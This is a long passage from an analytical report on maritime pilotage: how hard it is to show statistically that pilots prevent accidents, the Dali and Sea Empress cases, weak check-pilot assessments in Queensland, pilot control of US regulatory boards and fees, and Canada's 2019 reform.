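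A ceremonial pilot could easily go unnoticed in such numbers. In a straight, well-marked channel, ships might have an accident once in 100,000 passages whether or not a pilot is aboard. A pilot who made 150 passages a year there for 30 years would have a 96% chance of retiring without an accident. The pilot, the port and the shipowners might all sincerely believe that skill was the reason.

Showing that pilots make a difference is harder still. If pilots halved a risk of 1 in 100,000 per passage, a study would need roughly 4.5 million passages with a pilot and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. The clubs estimate that the whole world has fewer piloted passages than that in a year. The Danish comparison needed only 1,810 ships because those without pilots grounded so often. Researchers are therefore most likely to find an effect in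 difficult waters, where pilots probably matter most, and a result from such waters is weak evidence of a pilot's value in an easy channel.

Near misses and departures from the planned track are common enough to compare over a few months. They would be a better measure of a pilot's work in easy waters, if people report them and if they predict accidents.

### What the Dali's pilots could and could not do

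On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali left Baltimore with a senior pilot and a trainee pilot aboard, lost power, and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), traced the first power failure to one loose wire in a switchboard. A badly placed label had kept the wire from going all the way into its connector.

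The pilots could hardly have known about the wire. When the senior pilot asked about the ship's condition during the master-pilot exchange, the master said it was in good working order, although it had lost power twice in port the day before. Two tugs helped the ship off its berth and left once it was steady in the main channel, as was normal in Baltimore.

The lights and steering failed at 01:25:00, and the engine stopped eight seconds later. The ship was about 3,200 feet from the bridge, moving at 8.9 knots, and would hit it in 4 minutes and 9 seconds. The senior pilot took over from the trainee. Power came back after 58 seconds but failed again about a minute later, and the engine never restarted.

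The senior pilot ordered the rudder to port, but a rudder has much less effect without a propeller pushing water past it. He called for a tug, but the one that answered was 3.5 miles away. He also ordered the crew to drop an anchor, which they could not release until 27 seconds before the impact. The bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the bow sideways, had not restarted, and it was of no use above 5 knots anyway. The board concluded that the pilots and crew had acted promptly, but that the ship was too close to the bridge for anything they did to work without propulsion.

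The senior pilot's telephone call did clear the bridge of traffic before the ship struck it. At 01:25:59 he told the pilots' dispatcher to have the bridge closed, in a call of about seven seconds. The dispatcher phoned the Maryland Transportation Authority's police, and by 01:28:21 officers had stopped traffic at both ends. The ship struck a pier 48 seconds later. Seven highway workers and an inspector were still on the bridge because nobody had warned them, and six of the workers died. The board thought that if someone had alerted the workers when the officers received their instructions, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up.

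A comparison of ships with and without pilots would count the Dali as an accident with a pilot aboard, even though the board concluded that the quick action to stop traffic had prevented more deaths. Insurers counting pilots' errors would presumably leave it out. Neither count would include the lives that the pilot's call helped to save. To measure that benefit, a study would have to compare how severe accidents are, as well as how often they happen.

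The warning also depended on luck. The police were already at both ends of the bridge because of the roadworks. Under the pilots' emergency procedure, the dispatcher was supposed to contact the Coast Guard, but he saw the transport authority's number on the list, went back to his earlier training and called the authority first. The pilots' association has since made that order of calls official. A visiting master without a pilot could have reported the blackout by radio, but probably would not have known whom to ask to close the bridge.

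## How pilots' competence is tested and kept

Accidents are too rare to show which pilots are good at the job. On Australia's Queensland coast, piloted ships had 14 collisions and groundings between July 1993 and October 2012, according to ATSB's *Safety issue investigation into Queensland Coastal Pilotage* (2012), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators. If traffic grew steadily, that is about one accident per 5,000 passages. Pilots there averaged fewer than 60 passages a year, so a typical pilot would have an accident about once in 80 years. A pilot five times as dangerous would still average about 17 years between accidents. Ports and regulators therefore need another way to find weak pilots.

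### What a licence records

Most requirements for becoming a pilot specify an amount of experience. By 1994 the US Coast Guard had approved ten apprenticeships run by state pilot associations. All lasted at least three years, but they required anywhere from 40 to 360 round trips, according to National Academies Press. Newly licensed pilots usually spent some years on small and medium-sized ships before piloting large ones, and promotion generally depended on experience rather than a formal assessment.

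Sea time and round trips show that a candidate had the chance to learn, but not what they learned. A candidate probably learns more from 360 trips than from 40. A local examination measures knowledge. Candidates for the American federal licence had to draw a chart of their route, marking courses, distances, depths and shoals, but someone could pass that test and still handle a ship badly.

An assessor can measure a pilot's performance in a simulator by watching what the pilot does when, for example, the engine fails in a narrow channel, but a certificate for attending a simulator course shows only that the pilot attended.

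Rules requiring pilots to have recent practice are often weak. In 1994 an American federal pilot could keep a licence for a route by making one round trip every five years or, if the route was long, just by reviewing the charts. Medical checks can identify pilots who are unfit to work, but they don't measure skill, and the Cosco Busan case showed that they don't protect anyone if the authorities ignore the results.

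The most direct test is to have a check pilot, an experienced colleague, ride along and assess the pilot at work. But this test measures performance only if the check pilot knows what standard to apply and is willing to fail someone.

### Weak pilots found by chance

In 1994, the US National Research Council found that neither the federal government nor the states had a programme for finding weak pilots before they had accidents. Once a pilot had an unrestricted licence, detection was "more by chance rather than by design". Pilots were reluctant to act against colleagues who were also friends and business partners. They worried about costing a colleague income, and about becoming liable for that colleague's mistakes if they took on any formal oversight.

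Informal checks can still catch lapses. Docking masters told the council that they soon heard about their lapses from tug crews, whom a bad order could endanger. The council found no figures on how often crews did this. It also found no quantitative proof that pilots were widely failing to meet safety standards. It thought the American systems could produce competent pilots, but complained that nobody systematically checked whether they stayed competent.

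Scheduled checks have since become more common. The IMO recommends that authorities confirm at least every five years that pilots are medically fit and still know their waters. Several Australian ports introduced check pilots during the 2000s, borrowing the idea from aviation. The national maritime regulator, AMSA, had introduced them for the Great Barrier Reef and the Torres Strait in 2003.

### The Sea Empress

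In Britain, the harbour authority decides what skill, experience and local knowledge its pilots need, and authorises those who qualify. The grounding of the tanker Sea Empress tested how well one authority had done this. The loaded ship struck rocks at the entrance to Milford Haven in Wales on 15 February 1996 and spilled about 72,000 tonnes of crude oil over the following week.

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the pilot had failed to keep the ship in the deepest part of the channel, partly because of inadequate training and experience with large tankers. The pilot and master had also not agreed on a plan. The pilot held a valid authorisation from the port, but the port's standard for granting it was too low.

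The Milford Haven Port Authority pleaded guilty to causing pollution. A judge fined it £4 million in 1999, and the Court of Appeal cut the fine to £750,000 the following year. The prosecution did not have to prove that the authority was at fault, so the conviction did not settle how much training a port owes its pilots. But the fine penalised the organisation that could improve that training, and it was far larger than the usual cap on an authority's civil liability for its pilots' mistakes.

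### Why investigators went to Queensland

In February 2009 the tanker Atlantic Blue grounded in the Torres Strait with a pilot aboard. The pilot's passage plan did not define how far the ship could safely stray from its track. Three check pilots had assessed him six times in the previous four years, and each time they marked that item as satisfactory. He was a check pilot himself. AMSA's check pilots had passed him, and he took this to mean that AMSA approved his methods. ATSB's *Pilotage SMS and check pilot regime* concluded that years of assessments had failed to correct the problem.

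Pilots had also been sending AMSA confidential safety reports. AMSA was concerned that commercial pressure might be affecting the whole system and told the investigators it would welcome a wider inquiry. They began one in December 2010.

The investigators sent 92 questions to all 82 licensed coastal pilots, and nearly all the pilots answered the main ones. The investigators also interviewed 22 pilots, met the three companies that supplied them, and examined records of assessments, incidents and rest. The ATSB reports that 51 of the 71 pilots who later commented on a draft supported it and two opposed it. The companies opposed it. Much of the evidence is pilots' testimony, and many pilots were unhappy with their companies over pay, transfers and contracts, which may have affected their answers. The assessment records are stronger evidence because the check pilots wrote them before the investigation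 began.

### Nobody in charge of safety

The inquiry's main finding was that no organisation was responsible for managing the risks of a pilotage. Since 2001 AMSA's rules had required the companies to have a safety management system, a documented way of identifying and controlling risks. But the rules defined a company as whoever assigned a pilot to a ship. The companies' systems therefore covered bookings, boats and helicopters, but not how to pilot. AMSA audited these systems and found no serious breaches.

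Individual pilots, almost all self-employed contractors, were responsible for piloting safely. Each had different passage plans, checklists and methods. This made it harder for a ship's crew to check the pilot, because they rarely had the pilot's plan before the pilot came aboard. One master who came regularly had collected several pilots' plans and had to ask which one the pilot would use that day.

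Trainees learned by watching different pilots. They needed a master's qualification but no experience of the reef, and could get a restricted licence after as few as four passages in an area with a check pilot. Most paid for much of their own training and earned little or nothing until they finished, so they had good reason to hurry. One pilot reported that, as a trainee, he had been able to buy his trainer's passage plans. The investigators thought new pilots probably needed a couple of years of working alone to become real local experts, but shipowners were paying for that expertise in the meantime.

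### Competition between the companies

Until 1993 a single service regulated by the Queensland government supplied all the pilots. The government then allowed competition, and by 2011 two companies, Australian Reef Pilots and Torres Pilots, had 95% of the market. A third, Hydro Pilots, worked only in Hydrographers Passage.

The companies paid pilots a fixed sum for each passage, so pilots earned more by taking faster ships and resting less between jobs. Half the pilots said that losing money conflicted with the priority they wanted to give safety. Pilots competed for work with colleagues at their own company as well as with rivals.

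Some pilots treated a rival company's pilot as a competitor even when their ships were close together. In the survey, pilots described 30 occasions in 2010 when they had taken urgent action to avoid a collision, and 17 of these involved another ship with a pilot. Several involved pilots from different companies, and many pilots said they were reluctant to call a rival on the radio. Requiring a pilot on both ships is less useful if the pilots are reluctant to talk to each other.

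Competition also weakened the rules on rest. A company without a rested pilot usually asked AMSA for an exemption instead of letting a competitor take the ship. AMSA granted 176 of these requests between 2006 and 2010 and refused three.

These details make it plausible that competition reduced safety, but they do not show that it caused more accidents. The inquiry did not compare accident rates before and after 1993. In the American study, shipping companies and independent pilots argued that no analysis of safety data supported such a link. Paying pilots by the passage may also have done more harm than having several companies compete, and a monopoly could pay its pilots the same way. By January 2013, Australian Reef Pilots had put 63% of its pilots on salaries while still competing for ships, according to ATSB's *Pilot fatigue management plan*.

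### Sleep

The Inner Route, behind the Great Barrier Reef, takes a ship 25 to 40 hours, and the pilot works alone. Pilots have to sleep during the passage, so they leave the bridge to the crew in stretches they consider easier, though AMSA had not approved any areas for this. A slow ship in ideal conditions might give the pilot about 14 hours of rest in eight breaks, but a fast one often allowed little or no sleep. One pilot reported sleeping for three hours in a 38-hour passage. More than 92% of the pilots who answered said they were sometimes very tired during or at the end of a pilotage.

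AMSA's fatigue plan set minimum rest periods between jobs, but hours of travel by boat or helicopter sometimes counted as rest, and nobody measured how much pilots slept. AMSA later tightened the plan. A study it commissioned did not clearly recommend using two pilots. AMSA then sought quotes for a field study of pilots' actual fatigue but dropped the idea because of the cost.

AMSA argued that the plan worked, partly because nobody had reported a fatigue-related pilotage incident since it became compulsory. That is weak evidence if pilots don't report incidents. The ATSB judged that AMSA had reduced the risk but not dealt with it adequately, because a pilot on the Inner Route still had to decide alone whether he was too tired.

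### Missing reports

Pilots said they had taken urgent action to avoid a collision or grounding 45 times in 4,729 passages in 2010. AMSA and the companies had recorded five such events. Pilots' reasons for not reporting included fear of their company or AMSA, embarrassment, and a belief that nothing would change. No coastal pilot had ever used the investigators' confidential reporting scheme.

AMSA and Torres Pilots disputed the finding, according to ATSB (2012). AMSA said that objective records, including those of its traffic service, did not support it. Torres Pilots called the evidence hearsay. Pilots may well have exaggerated or had different ideas of a near miss, so the tenfold gap is not a precise measure. But once people were paying attention, Torres Pilots recorded 33 reports in 2014, up from about six a year over the previous four years. The increase is much more likely to have come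 from fuller reporting by its pilots than from their work suddenly becoming five times as dangerous.

A low number of reports can therefore be a bad sign. Torres Pilots' register, which included defects and audit findings, had one entry for every 294 passages, while Australian Reef Pilots had one for every 62. In the port of Brisbane, which had a developed safety system for pilotage, pilots reported a risk event about once in 25 passages. The waters differ too much for a direct comparison, and these figures don't show that Torres Pilots was the safest.

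### 550 passes

Check pilots had carried out 550 assessments by January 2011, and no pilot had failed overall. The form had 14 criteria and more than 80 specific checks. A check pilot could mark "no" for half the checks under a criterion and still pass the pilot on it. AMSA's guidance described an unsatisfactory mark as "only the opinion of the check pilot". AMSA reviewed an assessment only if the pilot failed overall, so it filed all 550 without review.

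AMSA's records wrongly showed that no pilot had been found unsatisfactory, although a perfect pass rate could have been real, since all the pilots had qualified as ships' masters. Some check pilots had found colleagues unsatisfactory overall but had either not written it down or not sent the form to AMSA. They said they wanted to spare the pilot embarrassment or hardship.

Check pilots had several reasons to be lenient, and one told the inquiry that "the propensity for corruption is significant". The company whose pilot they were assessing paid them, sometimes less than it paid that pilot for the same trip. Failing a pilot could end that pilot's livelihood and leave the company short of staff. About three in ten pilots were check pilots, so the pilot being assessed might be the assessor next time, and some pairs swapped roles on the next passage.

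Torres Pilots replied that airlines also pay the people who check their pilots. The investigators answered that airlines employ their pilots and pay for any retraining, so a failed check does not create the same conflicts. Airlines also have standard procedures to check pilots against, while assessors in Queensland had little to go by except their own habits. Different assessors could grade the same pilot quite differently.

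Most pilots said that the system had improved their work, and they valued the chance to watch a colleague and exchange ideas. It was close to ceremonial as a test, though it probably did some good as training.

Ceremonial checks on pilots do not make pilotage itself ceremonial, since the pilots may have kept many ships off the reef while the checks did almost nothing. But such checks give no assurance that someone would notice if a pilot stopped being competent. They may even be worse than no checks, because the Atlantic Blue's pilot took passing them as proof that his methods were sound.

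### Sixteen years of remedies

AMSA had promised "more rigour and independence" in the check pilot system before the inquiry began. When the inquiry reported in October 2012, AMSA (2012) announced that it had acted on every issue. Some of the changes were substantial. AMSA had published standard passage plans in 2011, the companies were writing standard piloting procedures, and AMSA was revising its rules to make the companies responsible for managing risk.

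The check pilots improved much less. After the Rosco Poplar nearly grounded in 2022, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB 2024) again found large differences in how check pilots applied the standards. It concluded that the results of their checks were not "a valid and reliable indicator of competency" and that the system did not give AMSA the assurance it was meant to. It also found that AMSA had not analysed the results, although the inconsistencies were "readily apparent" in data AMSA had held for years.

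AMSA accepted the criticism. By April 2026 it had introduced a new form with a four-point grading scale and a digital record of the grades. It plans to review this record every six months for unusual patterns. Stricter training rules for check pilots took effect in July. The changes AMSA described do not include making check pilots independent of the companies, which 40% of pilots had asked for in the 2011 survey. In June 2026 the investigators were still waiting for data on whether the new system works.

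### How to tell whether a check is real

A failure rate is useful but ambiguous, because a low rate can come from lenient assessors, as in Queensland, and a high rate from assessors who fail people arbitrarily. It helps to know what happened after a pilot failed, such as whether the pilot had to retrain and whether a different assessor then passed them.

Disagreement between assessors is more informative, but simple agreement rates can mislead. Two assessors who pass everybody agree every time. Suppose two assessors each fail one pilot in ten at random. They both pass a pilot with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both fail one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they agree 82% of the time without any skill. But they fail the same pilot only about once in 100 assessments. If both could reliably recognise the weakest tenth, they would fail the same pilot about ten times in 100. A regulator should therefore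 check whether assessors fail the same pilots, not just how often they agree.

Even when assessors agree, their grades also have to predict something about the pilot's work, because assessors can share a mistake or all learn to give everyone a three out of four. Incident reports are a poor measure on their own, since a careful pilot may report more incidents. Departures from the planned track are better, because the traffic service could count them without relying on the pilot. If pilots with low grades leave the planned track no more often than pilots with high grades, after allowing for weather and the ships they handle, the grades are probably not measuring navigational skill.

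A simulator would make the comparison fairer, because every pilot could face the same engine failure or false GPS position. Several assessors could then grade the same recording without seeing one another's marks. In 2024 AMSA said it would consider adding a simulator test to the check voyage.

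## Whether pilots control the bodies that regulate them

Queensland's check pilots found it hard to fail their colleagues. Critics of American pilotage complain more broadly that pilots control the boards that decide who may become a pilot, who loses a licence and what ships pay. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's.

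The complaint usually combines three claims: that pilots keep qualified people out of the job, that they charge more than a safe service requires, and that the law forces pilots on ships that do not need them. Only the third claim implies that the role is ceremonial. Pilots who reserve jobs for relatives and overcharge could still keep ships from running aground, and opening entry or lowering fees would not make an unnecessary pilot useful.

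### The argument for capture

Critics argue that the boards that regulate pilotage will tend to favour pilots. Their premises are that pilots gain from the laws that require ships to use them, that pilots sit on the boards or choose who does, and that the boards decide who can become a pilot, how much pilots charge and which ships must take one.

Few people dispute that pilots gain, since a ship that must take a pilot usually has only one association to hire from. The other two premises hold in some states but not others. The conclusion also requires that pilots on a board vote for their own interests and that disinterested people would have decided differently. A pilot may be on the board because no other member knows how to judge piloting.

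### Who sits on the boards

Louisiana gives pilots the most control. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Board of River Port Pilot Commissioners*, the board that examines and disciplines New Orleans river port pilots consists of three active river port pilots, whom the governor appoints and can dismiss at will. The board for the river between New Orleans and Baton Rouge recommends the pilots who fill its vacancies, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Board of steamship pilot examiners*.

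Other boards mix pilots with their customers. The table draws on three more statutes: the Louisiana Legislature's *Board of Louisiana River Pilot Review and Oversight; creation; membership*, and the Florida Legislature's *Board of Pilot Commissioners* (2024) and *Rates of pilotage; Pilotage Rate Review Committee* (2026). It also draws on *Report on Pilotage Rate Setting Processes in the United States* (Tabler, 2020), a Seattle consultant's survey of 24 coastal states.

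| Board | Main task | Pilots | Shipping, ports and other business | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana river port pilot board | Entry and discipline | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Louisiana oversight board | Monitoring the pilot boards | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Louisiana fee commission | Fees | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Florida pilot board | Licences, pilot numbers and discipline | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Florida rate committee | Fees | 2 | 2 | 3 |
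| Oregon pilot board | Licences, discipline and fees | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In Louisiana and Florida, pilots hold a larger share of the seats on the boards that control entry and discipline than on the boards that set fees. In Oregon one board does all three, and pilots hold a third of its seats. Tabler found that the state's pilot commission set fees in only ten of the 24 states. Pilots had no majority on any of these commissions whose members he lists by occupation, and Georgia excluded pilots. In Maryland, Virginia and Washington, utility regulators set the fees, and in Pennsylvania and Delaware the legislature does. The charge that pilots vote themselves higher fees is therefore weak as a general account of American pilotage.

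Seats created by statute may also be empty. OPPAGA's *Options to Modify Harbor Pilot Oversight Could Improve Regulation and Rate Setting* (2010), a report by the Florida legislature's research office, found that in November 2009 pilots held five of the nine filled seats on the state's pilot board, and a non-pilot's seat was vacant. The terms of eight of the nine members had expired. The separate board that then set fees had four vacancies out of seven, and lacked the accountant and the master mariner that the law required. Pilots apparently gained their majority on the pilot board because nobody had filled the non-pilot's seat, so a profession can gain control of its regulator without any lobbying if a governor neglects to fill seats.

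The evidence of harm is better on discipline. After an accident in Louisiana in the 1980s, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an all-pilot board could not oversee its own association independently and had disciplined pilots inadequately. The legislature responded by adding review boards with some public members, according to National Academies Press, which also noted that the investigators had looked only briefly at other states. Louisiana created its present oversight board in 2004 but left the all-pilot board in place beneath it. L'Observateur's *Chaisson named to river pilot board*, a local news report, describes an earlier version of the oversight board with eleven members, including four pilots and three former judges. The board now has nine members, still including four pilots but only one former judge.

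### Relatives and friends

The most famous lawsuit about entry also came from Louisiana. *Kotch v. Board of River Port Pilot Comm'rs for Port of New Orleans*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1947, concerned men with at least 15 years' experience on the Mississippi and elsewhere. They piloted coastwise ships under federal licences, and until 1942 they also piloted every class of ship within the port of New Orleans. Louisiana then reserved the port work for state pilots.

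To become a state pilot, an applicant had to apprentice for six months under an existing one. The existing pilots chose apprentices by electing them to their association, and the plaintiffs said the pilots elected almost nobody except relatives and friends. The Louisiana courts had dismissed the case without a trial, so the Supreme Court assumed that this allegation was true.

Five of the nine justices upheld the system. Justice Black wrote that a state may treat groups differently unless its reason has nothing to do with the law's purpose. Pilots often lived in small settlements near the river mouth, where boys grew up learning the local weather and hazards. The legislature might have thought that apprentices would learn best from people who cared about their future, and that family tradition would help morale. It could weigh these benefits against what the court called "the obvious possibility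 of evil". Because it was enough that relatives might make better pilots, the court did not have to decide whether they did.

Justice Rutledge, writing for the four dissenters, said that "Blood is, in effect, made the crux of selection" (FindLaw). He accepted that training within families might be the most effective way to produce skilled pilots. But he thought the Constitution forbade a state to reserve a public job for certain families, just as it would forbid a statute reserving the job for John Smith's family.

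The justices disagreed about whether efficiency could justify inherited jobs, and nobody on either side suggested that the pilots were incompetent. The case is good evidence that pilots restricted entry, but it provides almost no evidence that pilotage was ceremonial. Louisiana had let the plaintiffs handle the same ships in the same port until 1942, which is the best evidence that the restriction went further than safety required. The opinions do not record how safely the plaintiffs had handled those ships.

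The dispute continued after the ruling, and in *Brechtel v. Board of Examiners* (1964), ten more federally licensed river pilots sued the state's pilot boards in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

Florida selects pilots more openly. Applicants for a vacancy take a state examination, and the highest scorer usually gets the job, according to OPPAGA. But the board declares a vacancy only when the port's pilot association asks for one. The successful candidate then trains with the port's pilots for at least two years, and the association must ask the board's permission before the candidate can take the final examination. The first examination makes it harder for pilots to favour relatives, but they can still keep their numbers down by choosing when to request a new pilot.

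### What antitrust law says about such boards

The strongest legal statement of the capture argument came from a case about North Carolina's dental board, where dentists held six of the eight seats. After dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth more cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists to stop, often warning that they were committing a crime. State law did not say that whitening teeth was dentistry.

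The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused North Carolina's dental board of restraining trade, and the board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The majority held that a board has no immunity if active members of the profession make up "a controlling number" of its decision-makers, unless the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must not be an active member of the profession, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance rather than merely be able to.

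The court was concerned that people who earn their living in a market may confuse their own interests with the public's, but it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. This is a more careful version of the capture argument because it does not depend on corruption.

The ruling does not threaten a pilotage requirement enacted by a legislature. It matters more when a board uses its discretion, for example by inventing a new reason to reject applicants. A board of three active pilots plainly has a controlling number of pilots. The governor's power to dismiss them would probably not count as active supervision, and a court might also doubt that the oversight board, where four of the nine members are pilots, provides it. Florida's board is a harder case because pilots hold exactly half the seats. A board that loses immunity can be sued, but it may still show that its rule was reasonable.

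Wilson, Watson and Batalden (2022) count more than a dozen antitrust suits against regulatory boards in ten states between 2015 and 2017, and warn that the threat of personal liability and triple damages may discourage practitioners from serving. A pilot board without pilots would be easier to defend in court but might not recognise bad piloting.

### Fees and incomes

Pilotage fees vary widely even within Florida. OPPAGA calculated that a ship of 23,200 gross tons drawing 20 feet would pay $598 for one trip at Fort Pierce, $1,092 at Port Everglades and $2,383 at Tampa. The distance to a berth was about 45 miles at Tampa and 2.5 at Port Everglades, so Tampa charged roughly twice as much for a trip 18 times as long. This suggests that fees do not closely follow the work involved, although some of the disproportion is reasonable because even a short trip needs a boat and a pilot on call.

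Pilots in Florida earned from about $100,000 to more than $400,000 a year, depending on the port, and those in Charleston and Savannah earned between $460,000 and $560,000. An experienced cruise ship captain earned $180,000 to $195,000. Cruise Industry News' *study reveals pilot compensation tops 368000* (2009) put the Florida average at over $368,000. That outlet serves an industry that pays pilots' fees and wants them lower, but its figure falls within the range that the legislature's researchers reported. The comparisons are rough because some associations pay for pensions and health insurance and others leave pilots to buy their own.

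High pay alone does not prove that pilots charge more than safety requires. A port has to attract experienced mariners to a job that involves climbing rope ladders. Under Florida law, pilots' pay should equal or exceed that of comparable maritime jobs, which sets a minimum but no maximum, and pilots and shipping companies disagree about which jobs are comparable. The number of well-qualified applicants for each vacancy would be a more useful measure. If there are twenty, the port could probably pay less and still fill the job, but even $400,000 may be too little if nobody applies.

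OPPAGA found that pilot associations measured their workload in different ways and that the Florida board accepted their figures without checking them. It warned that the board might approve unnecessary rate changes as a result. A board can therefore depend on pilots for its facts even if no pilot has a vote.

### When the customers sit on the board

Florida has tried two ways of keeping the rate-setters fair. The Florida Legislature's *Rates of pilotage; Pilotage Rate Review Board* (1999) kept pilots and most shipping interests off the board that set fees. In 2010 the state replaced that board with a committee that includes two pilots and two people from the shipping or cruise industry.

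The cruise lines' association applied for a 25% cut in the fees that cruise ships paid at PortMiami, and the committee voted for it in August 2014 (Maritime Reporter, 2014). The committee's two industry members were executives of Royal Caribbean and Carnival, whose ships would pay the lower fees. The port's pilots asked them to step aside, and they refused.

The cruise lines argued that the law deliberately put people with a stake in its decisions on the committee. But a state appeals court disqualified both executives in November 2015, after a similar ruling about Port Everglades that August, as CBS News reported. The court held that a reasonable person in the pilots' position would fear an unfair hearing. A year later, the Florida First District Court of Appeal denied another petition from the pilots in *Biscayne Bay Pilots, Inc. vs Florida-Caribbean Cruise Association* (2016).

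In this case it was the pilots who complained of a biased regulator, and the court agreed. Shipping companies can capture a rate board too, and they have an obvious reason to try. Their interests also conflict with one another. A 2018 proposal for Port Everglades would have lowered fees for cruise ships but raised them by an average of 108% for Crowley, a cargo line whose small ships called at the port often, according to the company's statement in *Crowley Urges Against Pilotage Fee Hike in Port Everglades* (Maritime Professional, 2018). A committee that balances pilots against "the industry" may still leave some pilotage customers unrepresented.

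Removing both sides from the decision does not end the disputes either. On the Great Lakes, the Coast Guard sets the American pilots' rates. Pilots sued over the 2014 rates, which they considered too low. Shipping companies and ports then challenged the 2016 rates, which the Coast Guard had based on Canadian pilots' pay plus 10%. A federal court found that the Coast Guard had not justified the extra 10% and had left out some of the revenue that pilots would receive. In 2020, in *American Great Lakes Ports Association v. Schultz*, an appeals court upheld that court's decision to leave the rates in force despite these errors. This is some improvement on disputes over who has a vote, because both sides had to argue about evidence and arithmetic.

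### Who decides which ships need a pilot

Pilot boards have much more say over who becomes a pilot than over which ships must take one. In the United States, legislatures and the Coast Guard set most of those requirements, and pilots can lobby them just as anyone else can.

Shipping interests have won some large exceptions. In 1985 the Coast Guard relaxed the rules for coastwise tank barges of up to 10,000 gross tons, which can carry 7 million gallons of oil or other hazardous cargo. The person in charge of the tug could "act as" pilot without taking a pilot's examination, after six months' service on towing vessels and 12 round trips. Tug officers certified their own qualifications, and the Coast Guard rarely asked for proof. Even a small tanker needed a licensed pilot on the same route if it exceeded 1,600 tons.

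The Coast Guard based this rule on an analysis of the costs of barge accidents and licensed pilots. Critics said during the National Academies Press study that the analysis had left out damage to natural resources and the risk of a major spill. The towing industry said its safety record was good and its officers knew the waters well. The Coast Guard's accident data were too poor for the study to settle the matter. Dredging companies also cited cost in persuading Congress to allow exemptions for their self-propelled ships.

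In Florida, shipping companies argue that satellite positioning, steerable propellers and wider channels have made pilots less necessary, while pilots reply that ships have grown larger and harder to handle. Both arguments have merit, and both sides have money at stake. Measuring what pilots add to safety on particular kinds of ship would be the best way to decide, but accidents are too rare for that in most ports. Canada's pilots' association sponsored a study of the value of pilots, but a study sponsored by the group it evaluates cannot substitute for that evidence.

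### The pilots' reply

Pilots defend their protected position as a safety measure. A shipowner loses money whenever a ship waits for fog to clear, and the ship's captain feels that pressure. Cruise Law News, a law blog, describes cruise lines paying captains bonuses for keeping to schedule. Someone on the bridge therefore has to be able to refuse to proceed. If owners could choose their pilots, they would tend to hire those who said yes, and cautious pilots would lose work. A pilot with a fixed fee and no rival can refuse without that risk.

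The argument does not assume that pilots are unusually virtuous, and it explains why a monopoly might be worth paying for. Florida law fits it fairly well. According to the Florida Legislature, pilots may not set their own fees, and they may refuse a ship only because of justifiable safety concerns or, when it is leaving, an unpaid bill. They also share their association's income. If 20 pilots share equally and one turns away a ship whose fee is $1,500, that pilot loses at most $75, and nothing if the ship sails the next morning.

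The pilots' position has some historical support. A 1917 government report, quoted in *Kotch*, described how competing pilots sailed far out to sea to reach ships before their rivals and took unnecessary risks, while ships sometimes could not find a pilot when they needed one. Shipping companies and insurers encouraged the pilots to form associations, so the customers apparently preferred a monopoly at the time. But the report was mainly about whether pilots would be available, not whether they would refuse dangerous orders.

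The reply can also be extended to defend high pay. A pilot who earns $400,000, and could earn $195,000 as a cruise captain, would give up $205,000 a year by losing the licence. That is a strong reason to be careful if careless pilots do lose their licences. In the three years to mid-2009, Florida's regulator received 54 complaints, most of them accidents that pilots had reported themselves, and the board disciplined three pilots. The heaviest penalty was a 14-day suspension with 18 months' probation. Many of the accidents may not have been the pilot's fault, but pilots had little reason to think their careers were in danger.

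Protection leaves pilots free to refuse to sail, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. John Cota took the Cosco Busan out in fog while other pilots in the same port, under the same rules, waited.

### Competition as a test

If the pilots are right, pilots who compete should refuse fewer dangerous passages than pilots who don't. Queensland is an unclear test, because its competing companies also paid pilots for each passage.

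There are examples of competition in American ports, but no measurements of its effects. Rival associations formed in Alaska, Florida, Hawaii and Oregon, generally after pilots fell out over money. Docking masters on the East Coast often have ties to tug companies that compete for business. The National Academies Press study raised the concern that a docking master might use fewer tugs than ideal to save the ship money, or use the company's own tug when a competitor's was more suitable. It found no data on whether this happened. It also looked at several kinds of pilotage organisation in western Europe and Canada, including civil servants, independent contractors and pilot-owned companies, and found that none had proved more effective than the others.

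Denmark later made a more deliberate change by letting private companies compete with the state's pilots, first for work in its ports and then, gradually, for passages through its straits. More shipowners stopped hiring a pilot for the easier northern part of the straits, but that change in what customers bought is little evidence of whether competing pilots became more willing to take risks.

The straits are also a poor place to test the pilots' argument. Pilotage there is voluntary for passing ships, so even a monopoly pilot can lose a customer by being too cautious. Danish ports would be a better test because some ships there must have a pilot but can choose between companies. Without waiting for accidents, a regulator could compare how often state and private pilots delayed or refused similar ships in similar weather.

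Until someone makes that comparison, the pilots' reply is plausible but unproven. It also justifies less than pilots sometimes suggest. It supports a fixed fee, shared income or a salary, and protection from losing work after a refusal. None of these requires pilots to choose their relatives as apprentices, control the number of licences or judge complaints against one another. A state could keep the monopoly and give those powers to someone else.

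### Separating the powers in Canada

Canada has partly separated the regulation of pilotage from its provision. Its four regional pilotage authorities used to provide pilots, license them and write the regulations for their own regions, subject to the government's approval. The 2018 review of the Pilotage Act judged the system safe but recommended separating these jobs. In 2019 Parliament moved the power to make regulations to the federal cabinet, which acts on the transport minister's recommendation, and made the minister responsible for licences and enforcement. The regional authorities continued to provide pilots and charge for them.

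The reform deals with the conflict between running a service and regulating it. It does not create competition, and in some regions the authority still has to buy its pilots' services from a corporation the pilots own. So there was little reason to expect lower fees, and ships kept any safety benefit that comes from pilots not competing for work.

Accident figures are unlikely to show whether the change made pilotage safer, because Canadian pilots already completed nearly all their assignments without incident. The effects should appear sooner in decisions that the old authorities had a stake in, such as how many ships' officers are certified to navigate without a pilot, how often pilots lose their licences, and whether the government ever removes any waters from the compulsory areas.

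## Pilots ashore and masters of autonomous ships

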